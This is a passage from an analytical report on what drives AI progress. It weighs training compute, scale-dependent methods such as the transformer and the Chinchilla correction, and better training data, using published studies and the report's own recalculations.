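The headline claim that compute explains 80–90% of performance differences at the frontier comes from a different calculation. Mertens and colleagues divided each model's performance among the terms of the equation and found that compute's share was 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5. These shares depend on the amount of compute chosen as the starting point. The published coefficients reproduce both shares if compute's contribution is measured from about 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly a millionth of what Llama 2 70B used. With a starting point of 10²¹ FLOP, the shares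 would be 62% and 84%. The 88% therefore mostly reflects GPT-4.5's advantage over a tiny model, and the table above is more relevant to why the frontier advanced.

Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis with MATH Level 5, a set of difficult mathematics problems. Compute's share for the best model was slightly lower, at 73% instead of 75%, and shared methods improved efficiency 11-fold instead of 7.5-fold. Compute still dominated, but techniques aimed at a particular skill seem to matter more on a test of that skill than on a broad test.

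### From differences between models to causes of progress

Differences in models' scores are weak evidence about what caused progress over time. If every developer adopts a better method at once, the method could greatly improve all their models, but it can't explain why one developer's model beats another's that year.

In Mertens and colleagues' data, a model at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times as much compute as one at the 5th. Suppose an analyst compares equal numbers of models from two years. Compute has the same average and that same spread in both years, but the models from the second year all share methods that are 7.5 times as efficient. Better methods therefore caused all the progress between the two years. But if compute follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, methods account for less than a fifth of the variation in effective compute among the models. Shared methods could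 therefore have been an important cause of progress even though Mertens and colleagues found only a small share for them.

Comparing the best models at two dates avoids this problem, but it relies on a large extrapolation. According to the equation, a model trained with the Llama 2 recipe and as much compute as GPT-4.5 would have scored 89% and beaten GPT-4.5. Nobody has trained such a model, and under the Chinchilla rule it would have needed about 70 times as much text as the 2 trillion tokens used for Llama 2 70B.

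The equation also assumes that better methods don't change how much extra compute helps. This removes the order problem by ruling out the interaction that causes it. Mertens and colleagues tested the assumption by letting β vary between periods. Ten times the compute added 0.64 to the log-odds in the first period and 0.80 in the last. The difference was smaller than its standard error, so it was not statistically significant, but it could still be real. If the estimates are right, the extra compute in GPT-4.5 added 2.4 to the log-odds with the early methods and 3.0 with the later ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives other reasons to expect such an interaction.

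A bigger problem is that the value of β depends on which models are in the sample. Among the major developers' smaller models, ten times the compute adds 1.10 to the log-odds, but among their larger ones it adds only 0.47. The full-sample value of 0.79 therefore probably overstates compute's contribution at the frontier. If β is 0.47, the extra compute in GPT-4.5 added 1.7 to the log-odds, about two-thirds of the improvement.

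The estimates of shared progress are similarly unstable. In the full sample, nearly all of the 7.5-fold gain came between the first and second periods, with none between the second and third. The gain is about 2-fold for the major developers and is not statistically significant, but it is about 50-fold for the larger half of those developers' models. A few dozen models are too few to separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute when both were improving, so these figures are weak evidence that the field stopped finding better methods in 2024 or that large models benefited far more than small ones.

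*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) has a related problem. It measures how quickly people completed consulting, data analysis and management tasks with the help of different language models. It estimates the total reduction in time by comparing models by release date, and compute's contribution by comparing them by training compute. It attributes 56% of the reduction to compute and the remaining 44% to algorithms, although that remainder also includes whatever users learned about working with AI. But comparing models by compute alone can attribute some of the benefit of newer models' better methods to compute.

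Mertens and colleagues' comparisons within one company and period are more convincing, though they would still exaggerate the effect of compute if companies saved their best methods for their largest runs. Distillation makes the comparisons understate that effect, because it makes small models look unusually efficient.

Leaving out reasoning models also increases the share credited to compute. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten, including OpenAI's o1, and report that frontier progress depends less on scale with these models included, though compute remains the largest factor. Reasoning models have become much more important since the data ended in March 2025. Epoch AI found that after the first ones appeared in September 2024, the best score on its capability index rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models.

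### Undisclosed compute

Mertens and colleagues used estimates from the website LifeArchitect.AI for 16 models with undisclosed compute, and they acknowledge that these estimates are highly uncertain. One of the 16 models is GPT-4.5, the endpoint of the frontier comparison, estimated at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

That estimate looks too high. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, an eighth as much. An inflated estimate would also explain why GPT-4.5 appears so inefficient for an OpenAI model, since the equation predicts a better score for a model with that much compute. If GPT-4.5 used the same amount as Grok 4, its compute was 630 times that of Llama 2 70B, not 5,000 times. Compute would then account for 2.2 of the 2.5 improvement in log-odds, instead of 2.9.

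Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the 16 estimated models. This made DeepSeek V3, which scored 73.2% with 10^25.8 FLOP, the best model of the last period. Compute contributed 1.5 and shared methods 0.7, while the developer and model effects were negative. Their table gives the total change as 2.5, the same as for GPT-4.5, but this must be a mistake, because the listed contributions add up to only 1.2 and the scores imply a change of 1.8. With the total taken from the scores, compute accounts for 81% of the improvement.

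The next table combines these alternatives with the lower β for large models. Shares can exceed 100% because other contributions can be negative.

| Comparison with Llama 2 70B | Growth in compute | Log-odds per tenfold compute | Compute's share of the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, as published | 5,000-fold | 0.79 | 115% |
| GPT-4.5, with Grok 4's compute | 630-fold | 0.79 | 87% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 80-fold | 0.79 | 81% |
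| GPT-4.5, as published | 5,000-fold | 0.47 | 68% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 80-fold | 0.47 | 48% |

The values in the last two rows may be too low. If the compute estimates for the largest proprietary models are too high, these models will appear to have gained little from their extra compute, which would make 0.47 an underestimate. The main conclusion, that compute was the largest single source of frontier progress up to early 2025, holds under all these changes, though in the last row shared methods contribute almost as much. There is much weaker evidence that compute contributed 80–90%, or that technique barely mattered at the frontier.

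## Innovations whose gains grow with compute

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with training compute, so growth accounting, which assumes a fixed saving at every scale, doesn't describe it well. This growing advantage may account for most of the measured efficiency gains in pretraining.

### How a change of exponent works

Suppose that under both an old and a new method, the pretraining loss L falls towards its floor F as a power of training compute C:

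L − F = A·C^(−α)

Each method has its own A and α. The new method's compute-equivalent gain in a run of size C is then

gain = (A_old / A_new)^(1/α_old) · C^(α_new/α_old − 1)

If the exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every scale, so the innovation is scale-invariant. If the new method has a larger exponent, the gain grows with compute, so the innovation is scale-dependent.

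Small changes in the exponent matter because compute grows by such large factors. If α rises from 0.05 to 0.06, the gain grows as C to the power 0.2, so a thousandfold increase in compute raises it about fourfold. A method that cut the compute needed by a factor of 3 at 10²⁰ FLOP would cut it by a factor of about 12 at 10²³. If compute quadrupled every year, that thousandfold increase would take five years. Anyone comparing new models with the old method over that time would report that algorithms had improved by 32% a year, even though nobody had improved one.

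### Removing one component at a time

Hans Gundlach and six colleagues wrote *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* to find out which innovations produced the 22,000-fold gain implied by Ho and colleagues' trend. They started with a small transformer (3.6 million parameters) with the usual modern components. They replaced one component at a time with an older version (an ablation) and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. The table shows how much compute each modern component saved.

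| Modern component | Gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising the signal before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimiser, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word positions | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU activation function | 1.17 |
| A simpler form of normalisation (RMSNorm) | 1.09 |
| Newer schedule for the learning rate | under 1.05 |

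Researchers usually assume that such gains multiply. To test this, the team built a "retro" transformer, similar to the 2017 original, with four of the older components at once. The separate gains multiply to 3.55, but the modern transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the retro one. For the whole path from an LSTM to a modern transformer, the separate gains multiply to 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9. The team attributes these gaps to the way the components of a modern design depend on each other. They compare an ablation to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which might run worse than the Model T did.

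The two comparisons aren't independent evidence of this overlap, since the 21.7 includes the same 3.55. The size of the overlap also depends on how the gains are measured. The combined gains of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted to many runs. Comparing individual training runs instead gives 2.7 and 5.9. A combined gain of 2.7 isn't very far below 3.55, so the overlap may be much smaller than it appears from the fitted curves.

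Either way, the gains in small models are less than tenfold in total. The team estimated from other papers that innovations they didn't test, such as better tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens), add less than another tenfold. The combined gain is therefore less than 100-fold, far short of 22,000.

### LSTMs and transformers at different sizes

The team trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes on the same collection of web text to see whether the gains grow with scale. The smallest models had about 1.6 million parameters, the largest LSTM about 20 million, and the largest transformer 29 million. The team chose learning rates separately for each design and set F to 1.9.

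The fitted exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern transformer. By the formula above, the transformer's gain grows as compute to the power 0.39, so a thousandfold increase in compute raises the gain about 15-fold. The curves cross at roughly 10¹³ FLOP, so the LSTM should be the better choice for extremely small runs.

The retro transformer had an exponent of 0.089, so the later components barely changed the slope. The team treats them as scale-invariant, which is an approximation, because even a difference of 0.004 in the exponent would nearly double the gain between 10¹⁶ and 10²² FLOP. The choice of optimiser also had little effect on the slope.

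### Correcting the Kaplan rule

The Chinchilla rule replaced one that Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020. For 10²³ FLOP of training compute, the Kaplan rule gives a model of about 220 billion parameters and 75 billion tokens of text, while the Chinchilla rule gives about 15 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* calculates the gain from this correction without training any models. The calculation assumes that the Chinchilla team's loss formula is correct:

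L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

It then finds the loss of a model that follows the Kaplan rule and the compute a developer following the Chinchilla rule would need to reach the same loss. The table shows the resulting equation's values at different scales.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain from the Chinchilla rule |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 2.6 |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0 |
| 10²² | 3.4 |
| 10²³ | 7.3 |
| 10²⁵ | 46 |

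As compute increases, the gain shrinks and then grows, because the Kaplan rule happens to be nearly right at around 10¹⁹ FLOP. The gain therefore depends on scale even though no exponent in the loss formula changed.

These figures overstate what developers gained, because developers didn't follow the Kaplan rule exactly. OpenAI trained GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model, on 300 billion tokens. With the same compute, the Kaplan rule would have meant a model about three times as large, trained on a third as much text. By the same loss formula, switching to the Chinchilla rule would have cut GPT-3's compute by a factor of about 3, compared with 11 for a model built strictly by the Kaplan rule.

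### Rebuilding the historical gain

Combining these results, the team estimated that 2023 methods were 3,360 times as efficient as an LSTM at that year's training compute. Replacing the LSTM with a transformer trained by the Kaplan rule contributed a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction a factor of 3.7, and everything else they counted a factor of about 2.6. The first two changes, which depend on scale, make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

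This leaves a factor of 6.5 between the reconstruction and the 22,000-fold estimate. The reconstruction covers 81% of that estimate on a logarithmic scale, but only 15% on a linear scale (3,360 out of 22,000). The gap used to be smaller, because *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gave a total of 6,930 before its revision in November 2026. The abstract on the ICML conference website still gives that figure. Since the revision halved the total without changing the conclusion, the broad pattern is more trustworthy than any of the numbers.

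The missing factor could come from better data or many small, unmeasured improvements, but it doesn't need a special explanation, because the estimated trend is uncertain. At the slow end of the interval Ho and colleagues first published, the compute needed for a given loss halves every 14.3 months, which would imply a gain of only about 270-fold.

The total also depends heavily on which training runs represent 2023. The team followed the trend for notable models, and a Chinchilla gain of 3.7 corresponds to about 10²² FLOP. The largest runs that year were far bigger. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the fitted curves for the LSTM and the retro transformer imply that the two scale-dependent changes together gave a gain of about 12,000-fold, instead of 1,300-fold.

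It is harder to establish whether Ho and colleagues' equation counted scaling as progress over time. The equation adjusts for each model's size and data, so if transformers from 2023 had been no better than equally large ones from 2018, a big enough sample would have shown it. But it gives LSTMs and transformers the same exponents, and most of the newer models were larger, so a regression can easily count the transformer's steeper curve as an effect of time.

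Anson Ho, who led that study, largely accepts the criticism. In Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress*, he notes that at his best guess of tenfold a year, efficiency would have improved a million-fold between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Yet the two models' designs don't look very different. A few innovations whose gains grow with scale would help explain how such similar designs could differ so much in efficiency. He doesn't think they explain everything, because models also improved during a recent year in which training compute grew little.

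Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates how much efficiency would have improved if developers had never scaled up, using figures from the first version of the study. That version put the gain over LSTMs at 21,400-fold by 2025. If training compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain would have been 155-fold, with efficiency doubling about every 13 months instead of every 7. Almost all of this smaller gain would still have come from the switch to transformers.

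### The choice of baseline

If gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on which older method an analyst uses as the baseline. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* illustrates this with a series of models that use the same modern recipe, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but doesn't grow relative to an ordinary modern transformer, because their advantage over it stays at twofold.

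When the baseline is a transformer trained by the Kaplan rule, even the gain's growth rate changes over time. The table above shows no gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP, but at around 10²² FLOP, a tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles the gain. All these results are correct and describe the same models.

An LSTM is a reasonable baseline for a history of the field, but a poor one for predicting what researchers will find next. A forecaster needs to compare new methods with the best ones already in use, at the same amount of compute.

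By that standard, progress looks much slower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that, apart from the transformer and the correct choice of its settings, improvements to the core learning method have raised training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. The estimate is informal, and its writer says he has no experience of training language models. It also leaves out better data, techniques for handling long texts and faster use of the hardware.

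### Compute-dependent and compute-independent advances

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, make a similar distinction. They call an advance compute-independent if it helps about equally at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if it helps little or does harm at low compute but helps a lot at high compute. They draw it to inform policy, since limits on chip access should do less to stop compute-independent progress.

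From published results, they estimate a gain of 20- to 50-fold for the transformer and 7- to 11-fold for mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many specialised sub-networks. They classify both as compute-dependent. The compute-independent advances they examined each gave a gain of less than twofold. Their transformer estimate comes from the original 2017 translation experiments, where the rival systems included an ensemble, meaning several models working together. This estimate is a useful check on the LSTM curves, which imply a gain of about 90-fold for a retro transformer at the compute of the smaller 2017 model. The two methods are very different but agree to within a factor of about five, though only at 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP.

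Sanderson and colleagues also ran their own tests on two sizes of a GPT-2-style model. Three of the methods concern attention, the part of a transformer that relates each token to earlier ones. Sparse attention skips some earlier tokens, multi-query attention shares calculations to save memory, and FlashAttention arranges the same operations so they run faster.

| Method | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters |
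|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |

Sanderson and colleagues say these results support their classification. As they expected, the last two methods did harm in the smaller model and much less in the larger one. But the gains from the supposedly compute-independent methods shrank a lot when the model roughly doubled in size, and the combined gain fell by almost half. If that trend continued, these methods would help little in a large model.

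The results also seem to contain an error. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a loss of 3.418, compared with 3.542 for the baseline. It must therefore have matched the baseline's final loss before the end of training, so by the paper's definition its gain should be above 1, not 0.96. The same applies to multi-query attention. Correcting this would strengthen the case that these methods improve with scale, but two model sizes are too few to estimate a trend. The experiments also left out the transformer and mixture-of-experts, where scale dependence matters most.

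### Small models and long extrapolations

The biggest weakness of the LSTM comparison is its small scale. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the reconstruction extends their curve by about five orders of magnitude. The fits are very good within the measured range, with an uncertainty of only 0.001 in the LSTM's exponent, but that is weak evidence that the curves stay straight beyond it. As Epoch AI notes, the degree of scale dependence might also change with scale.

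The team tested how much the total gain changes if the difference between the two exponents is 25% larger or smaller. When the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP is held fixed, the gain ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Without that constraint, it ranges from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold, although those extremes no longer match the experiments. In both tests, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction still produce most of the gain.

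A 25% error is plausible because exponents depend on more than the model's design. The Chinchilla team used different data and a different tokenizer and found an exponent of 0.154 for transformers, far above 0.093. Better settings could also make LSTMs scale better. Researchers took years to learn how to scale transformers properly, and hardly anyone has made the same effort for LSTMs. Gundlach's team did check some obvious alternatives. A two-layer LSTM did worse than their one-layer version at every size, and turning off dropout, a standard technique against overfitting, lowered an LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9.

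The experiments also used training passages of only 128 tokens. With longer passages, an LSTM has more trouble using information from far back, but the compute needed for a transformer's attention grows with the square of the length, so it isn't clear whether the transformer's advantage would be larger or smaller.

Another problem is that the 352-fold gain is measured against the LSTM as it existed before the transformer. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) compares transformers with xLSTM, a modern descendant of the LSTM, and finds that xLSTM reaches a lower training loss for the same compute. The old LSTM is the right baseline for measuring what the field gained by switching in 2017, but not for estimating how far behind the field would be without the transformer, because researchers would have kept improving LSTMs. They might not have got as far as xLSTM, whose designers could learn from years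 of work on transformers.

The reconstruction probably understates how much the gain from mixture-of-experts depends on scale, because it uses a constant twofold gain taken from earlier papers. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models and found that the gain grows with compute as a power law. They predicted that one design would reduce the compute needed by more than a factor of 7 at 10²² FLOP, then tested the prediction with a model that uses 0.85 billion parameters for each token. It slightly outperformed an ordinary model with 6.1 billion parameters after both were trained on the same trillion tokens.

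A commenter on *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the team's online announcement of their study, explained why earlier papers may have found smaller gains from mixture-of-experts models. These models need more text per active parameter than ordinary ones, so a comparison will understate the gain unless it gives each design its own best amount of data. The commenter read one careful study as showing a 3- to 6-fold gain, depending on how few of the experts are active.

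Replacing the assumed factor of 2 with 7 would raise the reconstructed total to almost 12,000-fold and the scale-dependent share to 97%. However, the more efficient mixture-of-experts designs mostly arrived after 2023, so they can't explain the gap in a history that ends that year. They are more useful as evidence that scale-dependent innovation has continued since Chinchilla.

The study also leaves out a lot of what has improved language models. It has no experiments on training data and doesn't cover reinforcement learning. Gundlach replied to critics that such later innovations are important but outside the paper's scope, because the paper was meant to explain an estimate that ends in 2023. That is a fair defence, but the 88% therefore applies only to pretraining methods from that period.

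The gains from reinforcement learning may well depend on scale too. Forethought notes that a model has to succeed at a task some of the time before training can reinforce its successes, and that small models stop improving at a much lower level than large ones. But nobody has measured those gains at different scales the way Gundlach's team did for pretraining.

### Who deserves the credit

The LSTM and transformer curves show how much the division of credit depends on the order of the changes. By the published fits, a retro transformer with the right balance of parameters and data needs about 29 times less compute than an LSTM at 10¹⁷ FLOP, and about 1,300 times less at 10²². If a developer goes from an LSTM at the smaller scale to a transformer at the larger one, the transformer gets 18% of the credit on a logarithmic scale when the design switch comes first and 38% when the scale-up comes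 first. Switching to the transformer without scaling up gives a 29-fold gain, and the remaining factor of about 44 requires both changes.

One argument for crediting the joint part to scaling is that large runs make scale-dependent ideas easier to find. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had invented the transformer by 2026. Even a badly built one might then be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, instead of 1,000 times, and researchers could hardly miss that advantage. Chinchilla's history fits this pattern. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the mistake in the Kaplan rule lasted until 2022 partly because it did little harm in smaller runs, and that researchers found it soon after it started to matter.

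This argument works less well for the transformer, because researchers could already see at the scale of 2017 that it was much better than its rivals. Developers might not have paid for runs of 10²² FLOP with only LSTMs. The expected return on scaling depends on the exponent, so a better design can lead developers to spend more on compute, which later increases the design's value.

The transformer deserves more credit for how good models are now than for their recent progress. In 2023, a laboratory that knew only about LSTMs would have gained a factor of more than 1,000 by learning about transformers. But every serious developer already knew about them, so further growth in their advantage came from larger training runs. If compute were fixed, as in a software intelligence explosion, that growth would stop, and further gains would have to come from methods that beat current transformers at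 the same scale.

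## Whether better training data counts as a new idea

A developer can also get a better model from the same design and compute by training it on better data. Most estimates of algorithmic efficiency count this as algorithmic progress, because they attribute any improvement that isn't due to more compute to algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, for example, uses "training recipe" to mean algorithms and data together. Suppose a company trains two models with the same code and compute, and the second scores 0.1 higher on the capability index only because it was trained on cleaner web pages. With k at 0.168, the method would count this as a 1.8-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency.

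Ho and colleagues have a similar problem. A newer model might need fewer tokens because the text is more useful or because the model learns more from the same text. Their equation doesn't separate these two effects, so they say their estimate covers both.

Better data probably explains little of that estimate, though. Steve Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that Ho and colleagues measured loss on fixed collections of text, and that better training data lowers this loss only slightly. Benchmark scores depend much more on training data.

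### Four ways to improve the data

More text is mainly an input. A developer has to collect and process it, and the FLOP count includes the compute used to train on it. But the count is the same whether a model is trained once on a trillion different tokens or ten times on the same 100 billion. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) cites earlier research that found diminishing returns after about four passes through the same text. A larger collection can therefore improve a model without any increase in compute, and an analyst who relies on the FLOP count would attribute the improvement to a better algorithm.

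Once someone has paid to make a dataset, other laboratories can copy it for almost nothing, which they can't do with chips. A public dataset therefore counts as an idea under this report's test, even if making it depended more on money than on insight.

Better filtering is closer to a pure idea. DCLM-Baseline is a public dataset made by removing duplicates from a web crawl and keeping the pages that a small classifier rates highly. By Mohri and colleagues' count, this leaves 2.1% of the crawl. A rival can reuse the classifier with little compute, but finding a good one takes a lot, because researchers have to train models on many different selections of text to see which works best.

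Synthetic data, which a model generates, is both an idea and an input, because copying the technique takes no compute but generating the data does. The measured gain can depend on whether analysts count that compute. DistilBERT's training run used 3% of the larger model's compute, which looks like a gain of about 33-fold. Including the larger model's compute would bring the total to 103% and eliminate the gain. Dividing the larger model's compute among ten small models would bring each one's total to 13%, for a gain of nearly eightfold.

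A commenter on Byrnes's essay argued that gains from synthetic data are purely algorithmic. The commenter's example was AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned only from games against itself, so a better algorithm produced all of its data. This is a good argument for crediting the method, but playing the games still took compute.

Expert data and training environments look most like inputs, though choosing which tasks to commission and how to grade them takes some insight. An environment is a simulated workplace where a model attempts tasks and receives a score. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) describes how OpenAI reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations.

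### Millidge's argument

Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren, 2025) makes the best-known case that data explains most of the measured gains. He argues that forecasters should divide progress into compute, algorithms and data. In his experience as an AI researcher, few purely algorithmic changes have had a large effect in recent years, apart from reinforcement learning and some changes to the later stages of training, which themselves depend on data.

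His main example is Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025 with almost the same architecture and training setup as Llama 2 from 2023. Qwen3 performs far better, and he attributes the difference almost entirely to data. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. He compares this to the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores over the twentieth century. A child whose parents have drilled them for an exam will score higher than an equally able child who has never seen one. Llama 2 would probably still do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests models on those.

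He also points to spending on data labelling. Scale AI and Surge AI each had revenue of around $1 billion, which he believes came mostly from large AI laboratories.

The Qwen3 comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't hold compute constant. As Beren acknowledges, Qwen3's dataset was also bigger, and training on more text takes more compute. High spending on data is weak evidence too, because companies might pay billions for data that improves their models only a little.

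Anson Ho of Epoch AI thinks that better data probably accounts for much of the measured progress, but he isn't sure the numbers support this. Some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast gains. But he thinks better data explains the recent progress at nearly constant compute better than scale-dependent methods do.

Beren admitted that he had no detailed evidence and suggested a way to get some. Researchers could train models using 2022 and 2025 recipes, each on both 2022 and 2025 data, with compute fixed, and see where the gains come from.

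### Patel and Han's experiment

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran a larger version of this test. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose an openly published model recipe and a public dataset. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and differed in architecture, optimiser and learning-rate schedule. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. OpenWebText has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, while UltraFineWeb draws on crawls of the whole web and uses much more sophisticated filtering.

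They trained combinations of recipes and datasets from scratch at five compute budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP. For each combination, they looked for the best balance between model size and amount of training text. All the models used the same tokenizer and a sequence length of 2,048 tokens.

The researchers compared models using OLMES, an average of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, because loss on a single collection of text would have been a poor way to compare models trained on different data. They then calculated how much less compute a newer recipe or dataset needed to match an older one's score.

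| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Newer data | 12.0 | 1.51 |
| Newer model recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 |
| Both | About 15 | 1.57 |

The first two gains are for a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, where the gain from data was 3.24 times the gain from model changes. The 15-fold figure is the joint yearly gain compounded over six years.

Patel and Han also tested whether the benefit of a newer recipe depended on the data. They trained a model with each of the 49 combinations of recipe and dataset at about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, then fitted each score as the sum of a recipe effect and a dataset effect. This sum explained 88% of the variance. They conclude that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent, with interactions and noise making up the other 12%.

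The combined gain suggests more overlap than that, because independent gains would multiply to 44, about three times the measured 15. Gundlach's team found a similar shortfall when they combined changes to the transformer. If Patel and Han measured both separate gains from the 2019 baseline, data accounts for 92% of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale when it changes first, but only 52% when the model recipe changes first. Data still contributes more than the model recipe, but perhaps only slightly more.

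The choice of benchmarks also favours some datasets over others. The Pile, a public collection that includes scientific papers, computer code, legal opinions and patents, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han explain that this material probably helps little with easy questions in ordinary English. Different data would probably have done better on a coding benchmark. Some of the 12-fold gain may therefore come from data that suits these tests, which fits Beren's exam comparison.

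The experiment also leaves out the largest algorithmic gains. It starts in 2019, after the transformer had replaced the LSTM, and it gives every recipe a good balance of parameters and text, which removes any gain from the Chinchilla correction. The model changes that Patel and Han list include no mixture-of-experts design. They also warn that they could do only limited tuning on each recipe, so the model-side figure is less certain than its error bars show.

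The data experiments didn't include synthetic or expert data. Most of the datasets tested are different selections from the same web crawl, so the 12-fold gain mainly measures better filtering and text extraction. That gain works out to about 1.5-fold a year, which is too small to explain the several-fold yearly gains in other estimates.

### Clean data in larger runs

Patel and Han caution that data quality may matter less for larger models. Junk data takes up a small model's limited capacity, leaving less for useful material, while a large model may be able to learn from a much messier collection.

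Mohri and colleagues found evidence that the benefit of filtering depends on model size and training length. They trained models on a random sample of 670 million tokens of unfiltered web text and on five filtered versions of the sample. Their smallest model did better when trained on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered text, however long they trained it. Models with at least 330 million parameters did best when trained on the unfiltered text, after enough passes through it. A model of that size even improved when they added documents with the words in random order, which still contain some information about which words appear together.

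With larger samples, unfiltered text needed much more compute to outperform filtered text. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate that a full web crawl of 240 trillion tokens would outperform one standard filtered version at around 10³⁰ FLOP. That is about 2,000 times the compute of the largest known training run, and reaching it would take nearly five years if compute grew fivefold a year. Filtering should therefore remain useful for some time. But if Mohri and colleagues are right, its compute-equivalent gain eventually shrinks with scale, while the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows.

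Other experiments give conflicting results on how strictly to filter when text is scarce. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that training repeatedly on a small, high-quality German collection worked better than training on new, randomly chosen text. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) found the reverse for a very strict filter, and concluded that a moderate filter with some repetition is probably best. It also found that mixture-of-experts models overfit more to repeated text, which would make strict filtering riskier for many of today's largest models.

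Some evidence suggests that better data still helps well above 10¹⁹ FLOP. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites a comparison of web datasets by Li and colleagues at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP. Most older datasets were within a factor of three of each other in efficiency, but Li and colleagues reported a tenfold gain for DCLM-Baseline. Nobody has published the same comparison at the scale of the largest models, where data might matter less than model changes.

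### Model research that makes large runs possible

Patel and Han's other main caution is that the most valuable model research may save no compute and instead let developers use more of it without training failing or becoming impractically slow. Beren's *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026) makes the same argument in detail. The argument is compatible with his view that data explains most of the measured efficiency gains.

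Some of these problems concern stability. If each layer of a network multiplies the size of the signal by 1.1, the signal grows almost 14,000-fold over 100 layers, while a factor of 0.9 leaves almost nothing. Residual connections reduce this problem by adding each layer's output to a running total instead of passing the signal only through the layers.

A less obvious problem is that attention can make training unstable in large models. The model scores each earlier token by comparing two lists of numbers, called a query and a key, and then takes the exponential of the score. The scores can grow until the exponentials exceed what the chip's number format can hold. Normalising the queries and keys prevents this, but it barely changes the loss of a small model, so an experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP will show almost no benefit from it.

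Memory can also limit scale. Each time a language model writes a token, it must read the stored keys and values for all earlier tokens. Chips calculate much faster than they fetch this data, so long texts become very slow. In grouped-query attention, several queries share one set of keys and values. If 64 queries share 8 sets, the stored data shrinks to an eighth. Beren credits this and related methods with extending the text a model can handle from thousands of tokens to hundreds of thousands.

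Mixture-of-experts designs have raised the practical limit on a model's total size. Beren estimates that the largest such models have about 10 trillion parameters, compared with hundreds of billions for the largest ordinary models.

A compute-equivalent gain is a poor measure of such methods. In a small run, the old method works just as well, so the gain is about 1. In a run large enough to make the old method fail, no amount of extra compute would make it match the new one, so the gain has no finite value. Patel and Han's 3.7-fold figure is therefore weak evidence of how much worse today's largest models would be without six years of model research.

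### Byrnes's breakdown

Byrnes divides what people call algorithmic progress into five categories:

- **The core learning algorithm.** This includes the transformer, the Chinchilla correction and smaller improvements since 2018.
- **Methods for long texts.** He thinks these are very important but doesn't know how to put a number on them.
- **Engineering for particular hardware.** These gains have a ceiling, since a chip can't be more than 100% busy.
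- **Data.** He includes expert data, distillation, other synthetic data and filtering.
- **Changes that efficiency doesn't capture.** Examples are reasoning and the ability to process images.

He used nanochat, the cheap open-source model that matches GPT-2, to test whether this breakdown was plausible. After accounting for cheaper hardware, a 100-fold saving remained, and he guessed that better data contributed a factor of 8, the learning algorithm 5 and engineering 2.5. Patel and Han later measured 12.0 for data and 3.7 for model changes from a similar starting point. His guesses were therefore reasonable for small models, though the agreement doesn't extend to large ones.

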